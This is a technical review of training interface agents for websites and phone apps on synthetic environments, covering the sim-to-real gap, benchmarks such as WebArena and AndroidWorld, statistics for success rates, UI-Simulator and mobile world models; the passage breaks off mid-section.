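# Training interface agents on synthetic environments: transfer to real websites and mobile apps, and robustness to unseen apps

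## Background: interface agents, generated training data and the benchmarks

An interface agent is a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text), that carries out a user's instructions by clicking, typing and scrolling in a website or app. For example, if a user types "add a contact named Maria Lopez", the agent opens the contacts app, finds the button for a new entry, fills in the name and saves it. Companies build such agents because much software has no API, so a program can use it only through the interface made for people.

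Real websites and apps are awkward places to train interface agents. A live shop changes its layout without notice, and only the company can restore it to its state before the agent placed an order. Researchers have therefore turned to synthetic environments, which are interfaces that a model or program generates for training. These environments are inexpensive and quick to reset, and an agent can do no harm in them. Experiments are needed to determine whether the skills learned there transfer to real websites and phones.

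### How an interface agent works

An agent runs in a loop. At each step, a program called the harness captures the current screen and passes it to the model along with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action, and the harness performs it on the page or phone. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open agents for desktop and web, sets that limit at 100 steps for most tests and 500 for the longest desktop workflows. The sequence of screens and actions from one attempt is called a trajectory.

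The screen reaches the model as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree, or as both. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the screen's elements, with entries such as "button, Save". With a tree the model can pick an element by its label or number. With a screenshot alone it has to name a point, and a point can miss. Trees have a weakness of their own: games and apps that paint their interface onto a blank canvas often supply no usable one, as Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*

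Interface agents choose from a short list of actions. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a platform that runs many models through one set-up, gives browser and desktop agents a mouse and keyboard (click, drag, scroll, type, press a key) and phone agents gestures such as tap, swipe and pinch. Coordinates run from 0 to 1000 along each side of the screen whatever its size, so (500, 500) is always the middle. A few shortcuts, such as launching an app by name, go beyond touch gestures. An agent trained with one action list or screen shape may meet a different one at test time, which is one reason skills fail to transfer.

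The agent is a policy π. At step t it assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to each possible next action aₜ, given the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) of observations and actions so far. This notation follows the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), but omits rewards. Observations differ from the app's true state. For example, the agent may see a "Saved" message on the screen, but it never sees the new row in the contacts database, which is part of the state.

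Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent chose the right action 95% of the time and could never undo a wrong one, it would finish a twelve-step task only 54% of the time (0.95^12). Real agents recover from some mistakes, but often they don't. Favreau and colleagues sorted 105 failed runs of a simple one-model phone agent by cause. Misreading the screen or missing the target caused 31 of the failures, and repeating an action that had already failed caused another 20.

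### Where the training data come from

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the actions in given trajectories. Reinforcement learning lets the model act and rewards success. Both need tasks, and supervised fine-tuning also needs finished trajectories. People can supply the trajectories, models can produce them inside real apps, or a generator can produce both the app and the trajectory.

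In the first case, annotators carry out tasks on a phone while software logs each screen and tap. AndroidControl and AMEX are two public collections of this kind. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenMobile* that models trained on such collections level off at around 30% on AndroidWorld, the main benchmark for phone agents, and they criticize the collections for noisy labels and a lack of written-out reasoning. The recordings are also fixed, so a model can copy them but cannot try a different action and see the result.

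Models can do the recording instead, still in real apps. In OS-Genesis, a program explores an app at random, and a language model then writes an instruction that the recorded steps would have fulfilled. Cheng and colleagues object that each task then covers only what one random walk happened to reach. Their method, OpenMobile, also starts with random walks, but it merges them into a map of the app that lists the functions of every screen. A vision-language model then writes tasks that combine functions from nearby and distant screens. To collect trajectories, OpenMobile lets the weaker model being trained attempt each task, while a monitor calls in a stronger model whenever the weaker one makes a mistake. Only the stronger model's steps become training targets, but the earlier mistakes stay in the history so that the weaker model learns to recover from them.

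Training on generated data, about 2,800 instructions and 34,000 steps in 20 apps, brought an 8-billion-parameter model (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 64.7% on AndroidWorld, twice the score from human recordings. The data was generated on AndroidWorld's own emulator but without its test instructions, so the score probably reflects new tasks in familiar apps. On MobileWorld, a harder phone benchmark, the score rose only from 9.4% to 17.4%.

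The third source, and the subject of this report, is trajectories from synthetic environments, in which the app itself is invented. Li and colleagues divide these environments by how they work inside. Some are made of code, often written by a language model. They store their state, a given button does the same thing every time, and a program can check the outcome. A coded environment that copies a particular real site or app is called a replica. Other environments have no app behind them, only a world model, which predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action. World models can produce endless variety without anyone building an app, but the predicted screens may be inconsistent with one another or may never appear in a real app.

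Reinforcement learning gives the strongest reason for wanting either kind. In a widely used recipe, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, and training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight attempts include two successes, with reward 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Each success then gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is why the NorthCUA team first selects tasks on which trial attempts come out differently. All the attempts also have to begin from the same state. That is easy for a program that can restore a database, and close to impossible on somebody's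 live shop.

The desktop benchmark OSWorld normally needs a full virtual machine. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt its desktop as a container that used about a sixth of the memory. Across 13 models, scores in the container differed from the original scores by 2.7 points on average. That is reassuring, but it was an easy case because the container holds the same applications as the virtual machine it replaces.

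### The sim-to-real gap

The difference between an agent's performance in the synthetic environment and in the real one is the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write it as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where ψ is some measure of performance, here the success rate (the share of test tasks completed), computed once in simulation (s) and once in the real environment (r). An agent that completes 70% of tasks in a mock shop and 55% in the real one has a gap of 15 percentage points.

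A small gap does not prove that training was useful, because an agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. Developers mostly care about the gain in the real environment, ψᵣ after training minus ψᵣ before, which can change independently of the gap. In *MobileGym* (2026), a study of a simulated phone platform, scores on 59 tasks in the simulator and on a physical Redmi phone differed by 1.7 points before training and 3.8 points after it. The success rate on the physical phone nevertheless rose. This was zero-shot transfer, meaning the agent was tested in the real environment without first training there.

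Liu and colleagues divide the gap according to the elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step: observations, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. Two of them, with other co-authors, tested disturbances of the first three kinds on phones by building *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026), which adds 24 types of disturbance to AndroidWorld. Eight open agents scored between 13 and 36 points lower with the disturbances.

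The observation gap is a difference in the input the agent receives. A synthetic app may always appear in one font size and colour theme, while the owner of a real phone may have enlarged the text. In the AndroidReality tests, changes of this kind hurt performance more evenly across all the agents than other kinds did. Many agents kept tapping the spot where a button used to be, even after missing.

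The action gap is a difference between what the agent orders and what happens. Real taps get lost or land late. This did the least damage, since agents tend to repeat an action when the screen fails to change. (Repeating is a fine habit with a menu and a bad one with a "Pay" button, so the benchmark may flatter it.)

The transition gap is a difference in which screen follows an action. The checkout button in a mock shop leads to the checkout, but in a real shop it may lead to an advertisement, a consent form or a request to rate the app. Agents' losses from this gap ranged from about 2 points to about 30, and some agents dismissed the interruption correctly but then lost track of the original task.

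The reward gap is a difference between training and real use in what counts as success. If a mock travel site rewards the agent whenever a booking exists, the agent is rewarded even for booking the wrong fare, which would leave a real traveller with the wrong ticket. Scorers also commonly reject correct work. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers checked runs on all 165 tasks of a web benchmark and found that exact text matching could fail an agent whose answer was right but in an unexpected format. An agent trained with such a scorer partly learns to produce the expected format.

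Work on interface agents often uses domain randomisation, a technique from robotics. Researchers randomly vary fonts, layouts and delays in simulation, hoping that the real interface will look like one more variation.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on web agents comes from tests on *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on a shop, a forum, a content management system, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab. Researchers host these sites on their own servers. The sites work normally, but the shop has no customers and the forum has no members. Scoring relies mainly on program checks, which compare the agent's answer or the site's stored state with the expected result. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, while people completed 78.2% of a sample.

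As of late 2026, the leading systems score between about 71% and 76% on WebArena's 812 tasks. *cotomi Act* (2026) reports 75.7% on the full set. On the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, its system scored 80.4% and the people scored 78.2%, after three annotators corrected the automatic scorer's mistakes. The browser company Steel.dev keeps a tracker, with entries up to October 2026, that ranks WebTactix first at 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks, and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.2%. On WebArena-Verified, which has the same tasks with revised checks, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives 73.9% for its largest model and 71.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

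These figures are hard to compare. In the set-up of Zhou and colleagues, the same GPT-6 Astra scores 53.3% on WebArena, 18 points lower. The two set-ups use different checks and give the agent different input. The NorthCUA team supplies structured page references alongside the screenshot, while Zhou and colleagues rely on the screenshot. A comparison of two training methods is much more informative when one team runs both in the same harness. The best agents on the newer *WebArena-Pro* (2026) score 62.3%, so agents still have room to improve beyond the old benchmark.

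AndroidWorld is the equivalent benchmark for phones, with 116 task templates in 20 real Android apps (a calendar, maps, contacts, an expense tracker and others), which normally run on an emulated phone. Each template is a task with blanks, such as "add a contact named X", which the benchmark fills with new values from a random seed. Programs check the device's final state to determine whether the task succeeded. Favreau and colleagues report that five systems had scored 100% on the public leaderboard as of 9 November 2026, each on a single run through the tasks, compared with 80% for people. All five add planners, checkers and other helper code to their models. The best entry that makes one model call per step scored 80.2%, while Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-6 Astra at 84.5% in their own set-up. Agents with that much helper code have little room left to improve on AndroidWorld, but a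 high score there overstates how well an agent copes with other apps.

Four other benchmarks are common. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites. Outsiders can't inspect a live site's stored state, so each run is scored by a person or by a model judge, which decides from the record of the run whether the agent did the task. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) describes both procedures. Online Mind2Web has tasks from 136 popular sites, also run live. OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks in a virtual Ubuntu machine and uses programs to check the results. MobileWorld has 201 phone tasks across 20 apps, and many of them are long or involve several apps.

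| Benchmark | What the agent operates | Real product or stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Sites on the researchers' own servers | Stand-in: working software, no real users |
| AndroidWorld | Android apps on an emulated phone | Real apps, artificial content |
| WebVoyager | 15 live websites | Real |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live websites | Real |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs in a virtual machine | Real programs, artificial files |
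| MobileWorld | Phone apps, some with servers inside the test machine | Mixed |

When researchers train an agent on invented websites and test it on WebArena, they show transfer from one set of simulated sites to a better-made one. This is informative, because the agent was not trained on WebArena's sites, but it is weaker evidence than success on a live airline or bank site. WebVoyager scores do not always come from live sites. Zhou and colleagues, for example, run the benchmark on offline mirrors of its 15 sites. Live testing has a drawback too, because sites change and a task that was possible in March may be impossible in June.

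### What "unseen" can mean

Nearly every paper on agents reports results on unseen tasks, but "unseen" can mean very different things for, say, an agent that has practised "send X dollars to Y" in one payment app.

- New parameters: the template is the same and the amount and recipient change.
- New template: the app is the same but the job is different, say cancelling a transfer.
- New app: the agent has to send the money through a bank's app that was absent from its training data. This is the sense of "unseen app" used from here on.
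- New benchmark: apps, tasks and scorer all change together, and often the screen size and action list too.

A benchmark that only gives its tasks new parameters is a weak test, and one that keeps the parameters fixed is weaker. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) recorded one successful run by a strong model for each task it had solved, and wrote a script that replays the clicks without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, which resets to the same state every time, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On a subset of MobileWorld, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%. On their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which varies the data, the visual theme and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

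AndroidWorld varies its task parameters, which stops a replay script from working, but developers can still tune an agent to its 116 templates. According to a leaderboard note, one of the five systems at 100% used models trained on AndroidWorld tasks. Favreau and colleagues are unusually open about such tuning. Their final system averaged 98.0% on AndroidWorld with parameters they had never used, after 27 rounds of development on the same templates. On MobileMiniWoB++, which they had kept out of development, the final changes raised the system's score by 7.1 points, from 64.1% to about 71%. The gap between the two benchmarks is large, but it cannot all be attributed to overfitting, because MobileMiniWoB++ differs in kind, consisting of short exercises with web widgets.

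### How far to trust a success rate

A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, and each task is like an independent toss of a biased coin, the standard error of p is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. For 60% on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 116) = 0.0455, or 4.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 9 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 69%.

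Comparing two agents is harder, since both scores vary by chance. Two separate runs at around 60% need to differ by nearly 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, though running both agents on identical task instances reduces the difference needed. WebArena's 812 tasks give a smaller margin of error, about 3 points either way for a score of 74%, but the leading systems there are still tied. In the MobileGym result, one run of 59 tasks on a physical phone can be off by as much as 13 points, so the gaps of 1.7 and 3.8 points are indistinguishable from no gap, and a real gap of 8 or 10 points could easily go undetected.

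The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%. For an agent that completes all 116 tasks, it gives an implausible error of exactly zero. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a corrected version that works at these extremes. For this agent, it runs from 96.8% to 100%.

Their other objection is more serious for transfer. Tasks in the same app share menus, icons and quirks, so an agent that fails one is more likely to fail another, and the outcomes are not independent. In their simulations, a 95% interval that allowed only for the randomness of repeated attempts contained the true score just 17% of the time. AndroidWorld has about six templates per app, and if outcomes within an app had a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed figure, for illustration), the 9 points would grow to about 12.5. For a claim about unseen apps, the number of apps tested therefore matters more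 than the number of tasks.

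## UI-Simulator: training on screens written by a language model

An ordinary language model with no extra training is the easiest world model to set up. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, UI-Simulator, released in October 2025. Earlier projects first trained a world model on recordings of web pages. Wang and colleagues, at UCLA and Harvard, instead gave instructions and a few worked examples to GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. They argued that a model trained on front-end code and how-to text can already roughly predict what a shopping site does after a click on "Add to cart". They trained small agents on the screens GPT-4o-mini generated, then tested the agents on WebArena and AndroidWorld.

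### How the simulator writes a screen

UI-Simulator's screens are text from start to finish. Each one is an accessibility tree with a box of coordinates for every element.

UI-Simulator uses GPT-4o-mini to write a new screen in three calls. If an agent types "sneakers" into a shop's search box and presses Enter, the first call writes a one-sentence overview of the next screen, here a page of search results for sneakers, and notes any facts that later screens must be consistent with, such as the price of an item the user has bought. The second call drafts the page in ordinary language, with product names, prices and links. The prompt asks for at least six entries wherever a page lists similar things. The third call converts the draft into a tree and assigns coordinates to each element. Wang and colleagues split the work this way to make the screens more varied. When the model wrote the whole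 screen in one call, it kept to common, predictable content, and agents trained on that content did worse.

Fixed rules handle the actions whose results need no imagination. Typing adds the text to the field, and going back fetches the earlier page from a stack. Scrolling leaves the page alone and moves the window through which the agent sees it. If the window's corner is at (x, y), the agent sees every element whose box overlaps

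V = [x, x + 2400] × [y, y + 1080],

and scrolling down adds 1080 to y. A language model asked to rewrite the page after each scroll might change a price or lose a button.

The simulator can still generate the wrong page after a click. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the agent is reading a post in a deep-learning forum and clicks "Forums", which should bring up a list of all the forums on the site. The simulator instead writes a page called "Deep Learning Forums", full of threads on neural networks, because it has carried over the topic of the previous page.

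### Where the tasks come from

A teacher agent, also GPT-4o-mini, explores these screens to produce the trajectories, starting without any user instruction. Without guidance, it tended to pick the same one or two elements repeatedly, so Wang and colleagues make it propose a short-term goal, which they call a task control, before it acts. On a shop's home page, the goal might be to open the account page. Once the teacher judges that goal complete, it proposes another based on the new screen, such as checking the order history. It continues until it judges that the steps form a whole task.

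The model writes the instruction last, summarising the finished steps as a request that a user might have made. It then rewrites the teacher's reasoning at each step to fit that request. If a page holds facts worth asking about, the model can add a question, so that the agent also learns to read answers off the screen. A filter then removes trajectories with actions on elements that don't exist, or with reasoning that describes a different action from the one the agent takes. OS-Genesis also writes instructions from finished steps, but does so inside real apps. Instructions written this way are always possible to carry out, since steps that fulfil them already exist.

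UI-Simulator produced about 2,000 web trajectories, averaging 3.3 steps, and 1,300 phone trajectories of about 5 steps. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost at 2 cents per web trajectory and 4 cents per phone trajectory, which puts the total under $100.

Three annotators with computer science degrees checked samples of the data and judged that 91% of the web trajectories completed their task and 87.5% had reasonable screens. Only 77% had valid actions and 73% had consistent reasoning, so roughly a quarter of the web trajectories trained the agent on at least one apparent mistake. The paper's claim that satisfaction rates consistently reach 90% is therefore overstated.

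### Borrowing from the test environment, and choosing what to practise

Wang and colleagues also built a version that uses a small amount of data from the test environments. They recorded 1,647 screen changes on WebArena's sites and 683 in AndroidWorld's apps, about 25% and 10% of what OS-Genesis collected there. Before writing a new screen, the simulator searches this collection for the most similar moment, first by keywords in the action history, then by using GPT-4o to compare meaning, and finally by keywords in the screen and the history together. GPT-4o-mini then writes the new screen using the retrieved one as a model, changing names and contents while largely keeping the structure. This made the pages look more like WebArena's, and on the web set the share of trajectories with valid actions rose to 87%. The simulator sometimes copied too much from the retrieved page. For example, a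 search for "Byte Blaze" on the GitLab site returned the results of a different search.

The third version, UI-Simulator-Grow, adds data in rounds and tries to add only what the agent is ready to learn. After each round, Wang and colleagues take a fresh set of synthetic tasks and measure how far the agent disagrees with the teacher on each one:

L = −(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ* | hₜ),

where aₜ* is the teacher's action at step t, π(aₜ* | hₜ) is the probability that the agent gives it, and T is the number of steps. A low L means that the agent would already do nearly what the teacher did. They rank the tasks by L, drop the easiest and hardest quarters, and have the model write variants of the rest, so that "search running shoes" becomes "search slippers" with new screens to match. The agent also revisits the most typical tasks of the previous round, so that it doesn't forget them.

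### The results

The web agents started from Llama-3-8B and the phone agents from Qwen-2.5-7B, both small open models that read only text. The numbers in brackets in the table are tasks completed, out of 812 on WebArena and 116 on AndroidWorld.

| Training data | Recorded steps from the test environment | WebArena | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 2.34% (19) | 0% (0) |
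| Simulator only | None | 6.28% (51) | 8.6% (10) |
| Simulator with retrieval | 1,647 web, 683 phone | 6.40% (52) | 12.9% (15) |
| UI-Simulator-Grow | Same as the row above | 7.14% (58) | 13.4% (about 15.5) |
| OS-Genesis | About four times as many web, ten times as many phone | 6.16% (50) | 9.1% (about 10.5) |

(The half tasks suggest that some of the phone scores are averages of two runs.)

Training on the generated screens clearly helped. The rises from 19 tasks to 51 on WebArena and from 0 to 10 on AndroidWorld are far larger than chance would produce. Most of the other differences are too small to rank the methods. The simulator-only agent beat OS-Genesis by one task on WebArena and trailed it by half a task on AndroidWorld, although the paper's text reports a win there. The text also puts the retrieval agent 0.9 points ahead of OS-Genesis on WebArena and 2.2 points ahead of *NNetNav*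 (2024), another method that explores websites first and writes the instructions afterwards. The paper's table gives those leads as 0.24 and 1.6 points.

A tie with OS-Genesis is still a good result for the simulator, because OS-Genesis trained on the same sites and apps used in the test and had a stronger teacher, GPT-4o. The simulator-only agent trained on none of them, but its training sites were similar. GPT-4o-mini wrote pages for the same five kinds of site that WebArena contains, and Wang and colleagues adjusted the screens to the benchmark's format. A language model can also reproduce much of what GitLab looks like. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the agent would do on a different kind of site, such as a hospital's booking system.

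All of these agents were weak. GPT-4o, with no special training, completed 13.1% of the WebArena tasks in the same set-up, and the leading systems of late 2026 complete more than 70%. When an agent fails 94% of the time, a small gain might come from something trivial, such as learning to write commands in the format the benchmark expects. Wang and colleagues ran tests that provide evidence on this by removing or changing one part of the method. Each row below except the last is a variation on the retrieval agent.

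| Variation | WebArena | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with retrieval | 6.40% | 12.9% |
| Each screen written in one call | 4.06% | 9.1% |
| No task controls | 1.72% | 5.2% |
| Same pipeline, run in the test environment itself | 4.31% | 9.1% |
| OS-Genesis with equally few recorded steps | 1.48% | 5.2% |

The agent trained without task controls also learned the command format, but it finished 14 WebArena tasks, fewer than the untrained model's 19, so format alone can't explain the gain on the web. It might explain a fair part of the gain on the phone, where even the data without task controls raised the score from 0 to 5.2%. That data was also less varied. Wang and colleagues turned the task instructions into vectors and needed 118 independent directions to account for 90% of the variation, compared with 153 when the teacher had task controls.

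In the last row, Wang and colleagues gave OS-Genesis only as many recorded steps as the retrieval agent had seen, and the retrieval agent did about four times as well on the web and 2.5 times as well on the phone. But the simulator had used its 1,647 recorded steps to write about 6,600 new ones, while OS-Genesis trained only on the recorded steps. The comparison is good evidence that a simulator can make a small recording much more useful for training, but we can't infer much from it about whether a written step is more useful than a recorded one.

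### Shuffled layouts

Wang and colleagues tested whether training on many generated layouts prepares an agent for an unfamiliar one. They randomly shuffled the screen layouts in both benchmarks but kept the content and ensured that the same solution still worked.

On WebArena, the simulator-only agent fell from 6.28% to 5.54%, a loss of 6 tasks, and OS-Genesis fell from 6.16% to 4.43%, a loss of 14. On AndroidWorld, scores barely changed. The simulator-only agent went from 8.6% to 8.7%, and OS-Genesis from 9.1% to 8.7%.

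The web result is in the direction Wang and colleagues predicted, which makes sense because OS-Genesis had trained on WebArena's one fixed arrangement of each page. But the abstract's phrase "significantly better robustness" is too strong, because the two drops differ by 1.0 point, and the standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 points if the four runs were independent. The test is also narrow. These agents read text, so a shuffled layout is mainly a list of the same elements in a different order. The button wording and the number of steps to the goal did not change.

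### Why written screens might beat real ones

The most surprising result comes from a control in which Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline inside the test environment and collected a similar number of trajectories there. The resulting agent completed 35 WebArena tasks (4.31%), while the simulator-only agent completed 51. On AndroidWorld, the control agent scored 4.7% and the simulator-only agent 8.6%. The paper also lists a second AndroidWorld score for this control, 9.1%, beside the retrieval agent's 12.9%, and doesn't explain how the two runs differed. If the two sources of web data were equally good, a gap of 16 tasks would turn up by chance about one time in thirteen, so the WebArena result is only suggestive.

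According to the UI-Simulator paper, a real environment often gives an exploring agent nothing useful. If the teacher searches for a product that the shop doesn't stock, it gets an empty results page and the trajectory is wasted. If nobody has logged in beforehand, the teacher can't reach the account pages. With only a few accounts, the settings pages all look much the same. The simulator avoids these problems because its prompts specify that the user is always logged in and every search returns results.

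All of this is plausible, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many trajectories each problem spoiled, and they did not rerun the control with the problems fixed. Most of the problems look fixable. A researcher can log the agent in before it starts, or let it read the shop's catalogue before it chooses a search term. OpenMobile's map of each app's functions is a fix of this kind.

Other agents trained on data from real environments have scored much higher than 4.31%. *NNetNav* reports that Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena after training on trajectories collected on WebArena's own sites. When Wang and colleagues reproduced the method, they got 4.80%, but they used a slightly older base model and the benchmark's original harness, either of which could matter. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same NNetNav agent at 15.8%, and an agent trained on data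 from Go-Browse, a more structured exploration method, at 22.3%. Data from the test sites can therefore be very good training data, and the control's low score may reflect a pipeline that Wang and colleagues had designed for the simulator. Their point about sameness has more support. On the live sites of WebVoyager, the NNetNav agent trained only on WebArena's sites scored 28.1%, and the one trained on live sites scored 35.2%. On WebArena, the agent trained on its sites did better, with 16.3% against 9.5%.

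Simulated practice also gave better results than real practice in one other setting. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) introduces Simia, in which a language model imitates the responses of software tools, guided by the tools' specifications and a reference trajectory. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reinforcement learning with Simia gave better results on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, than reinforcement learning in the real environment. The survey suggests that the simulator's responses were more consistent and easier to explore. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, and the drawback is the same, since an agent that practises where every search succeeds has little chance to learn what to do when one fails. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *WebWorld* that their own web simulator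 tends to produce overly optimistic outcomes that suit whatever the agent just did, and warn that this could hold back learning. Delays are also missing, as are changes made by other users and site owners, which Li and colleagues list among the things that synthetic environments still model poorly.

### Later work with stronger models

Later researchers have mostly trained the simulator instead of repeating the experiment with a stronger prompted model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* points out that prompting is limited because instructions won't supply knowledge of a site's behavior that the model lacks.

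Xiao and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, measured how much training improves a simulator. They trained simulators on more than 400,000 recorded web trajectories, along with general chat data, and had GPT-4o judge how well each predicted page reflected the effect of the action. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27 out of 100 before this training and 70 after it. GPT-4o, the larger version of the model behind UI-Simulator, scored 60. Training agents on 8,000 trajectories generated with their simulator raised Qwen3-8B's score on WebArena from 9.8% to 20.7%, and Qwen3-14B's from 15.1% to 24.3%. So agents can still improve on WebArena by practising on written screens when the models are better and the scores much higher. Some of the increase in scores comes from the harness, since GPT-4o scores 26.6% in this set-up, twice what it scored for Wang and colleagues.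 Xiao and colleagues did not train an agent on the same number of real trajectories, so their results don't show whether written screens are better than real ones.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes two studies that did compare similar amounts of simulated and real training data, using simulators trained on benchmark recordings. On WebArena-Lite, WebSynthesis matched an agent trained on a comparable amount of real data. In Word2World, 1,000 simulated trajectories were as useful as 1,000 real ones.

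Ding and colleagues come closest to testing a stronger prompted simulator. They started from the NNetNav agents and improved them by reinforcement learning on simulated pages, replacing half of the simulated trajectories with expert recordings. They used two versions of the simulator, both based on GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. One had only instructions, and the other had first been trained on recorded page changes.

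| Simulator used in training | WebArena (hosted) | WebVoyager (live) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| GPT-oss-120b, instructions only | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b, trained on recordings | 31.0% | 35.4% |

With instructions only, the simulator raised the score on WebArena by 5 points but did not raise it on live websites. When Ding and colleagues left out the expert recordings and trained on simulated trajectories alone, the agents tended to do worse than an agent trained by imitation on real ones. This doesn't contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues found, because they compared their simulator-only agent with an untrained model, which is easier to beat than one that has already learned from real pages.

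Trajectory length is one reason for the trouble. Ding and colleagues got the best results with simulated trajectories of 4 or 5 steps. Longer ones did worse because they were more likely to include a badly wrong page. About 36% of the actions in their data lead to a whole new page, and their trained simulator got about 12% of those pages completely wrong, so each step has roughly a 4% chance of producing a badly wrong page. If such errors are independent, about 20% of five-step trajectories contain one, and nearly half of fifteen-step trajectories do. UI-Simulator's web trajectories averaged 3.3 steps, short enough to avoid most of these errors, but agents averaged between 12 and 19 steps per WebArena task in tests by Xiao and colleagues.

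The newest simulators are designed to extend that limit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that learns to predict environments across seven domains from the pre-training stage onwards, whereas earlier projects adapted a finished general-purpose model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* still lists drift, in which simulated pages become less realistic as the agent explores, as an open problem for simulators that write freely. The remedies it describes remove some of that freedom, for instance by keeping the app's state in a database or having the model write code that a browser displays.

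## Training on screens predicted by mobile world models

UI-Simulator's screens are text, but many phone agents work from screenshots, so a simulator for them has to produce images with every button in a particular place. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on such images and found that the training made it worse on one benchmark and better on another.

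### Four ways to predict the next screen

The team trained world models that predict the next screen in four different forms.

| Format | What the model produces | Typical cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in text | A description of what differs from the current screen | About 120 tokens | Cannot describe a completely new page |
| Full text | A description of the whole next screen | About 370 tokens | Buries the important detail among the rest |
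| Renderable code | An HTML page, which a browser turns into a picture | About 5,400 tokens | No photographs |
| Diffusion image | A screenshot drawn directly by an image generator | About 1.5 minutes | Garbled text |

The training data came from AndroidControl, AMEX and other public collections of human recordings. Claude and Gemini models wrote the descriptions and the HTML for each recorded screen. The team then dropped any screen whose HTML version looked too different from the original. They also showed Gemini the screens before and after each step, asked it for five guesses at the action, and kept the step only if the recorded action was among them.

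Only the last two formats give an agent a picture to tap on. The diffusion model was a poor choice for training. On a test of next-screen prediction, it scored 32 out of 100 for putting the right elements in the right places, while the 8-billion-parameter code model scored 79. It also took a minute and a half per screen, which was far too slow for collecting thousands of steps. Code keeps the text legible and gives every control a definite position, so the team used the code model as the training environment.

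Code predictions helped less than text predictions in unfamiliar apps. In a separate experiment on AndroidWorld, whose screens were absent from the world models' training data, an agent proposed three actions, a world model predicted the result of each, and a judge picked one. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, text descriptions of the predicted change raised the success rate from 50.6% to 66.6%, while rendered code raised it only to 53.4%. On a task that involved renaming an audio recording, the code model produced garbled file names such as "Record-1 presentation_fGwr.m4a".

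### Lower accuracy, higher success

For the training experiment, Xu and colleagues gave the code model the first screenshot and the instruction from AndroidControl tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B then tried to complete each task while the code model predicted every screen after the first. GPT-5.4 filtered the trajectories, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on those that remained.

The agent's first test used AndroidControl's recordings instead of live apps. The agent sees a recorded screen and proposes an action. Step accuracy, the share of proposals that match what the person did, fell from 40.2% to 28.7%, and accuracy on clicks alone fell from 39.4% to 20.7%. If clicks made up about three-fifths of the steps, the drop in click accuracy would account for the whole loss.

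On AndroidWorld, where the agent does operate the apps, the success rate rose from 40.1% to 45.0%, but fell to 41.6% with longer training. The team attributes the drop to the fact that the untrained model had collected all the trajectories at once, so further training mostly taught the agent to repeat its own habits.

The gain of 4.9 points, or about six tasks, is weak evidence that the training helped. Two single runs must differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The scores correspond to fractions of a task, so they are probably averages over several runs, but even with four independent runs of each agent the difference would need to be about 6 points. The team reports no error bars. The 45.0% is also the peak of a curve measured on the test benchmark itself, which tends to inflate a score. For comparison, moving the untrained model to a different harness,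 Mobile-Agent-v3.5, raised its score from 40.1% to 57.2%.

### Why the clicks moved to the middle

The agent's clicks became less accurate after training because they bunched around x = 499, almost exactly the middle of the screen on the 0-to-1000 scale.

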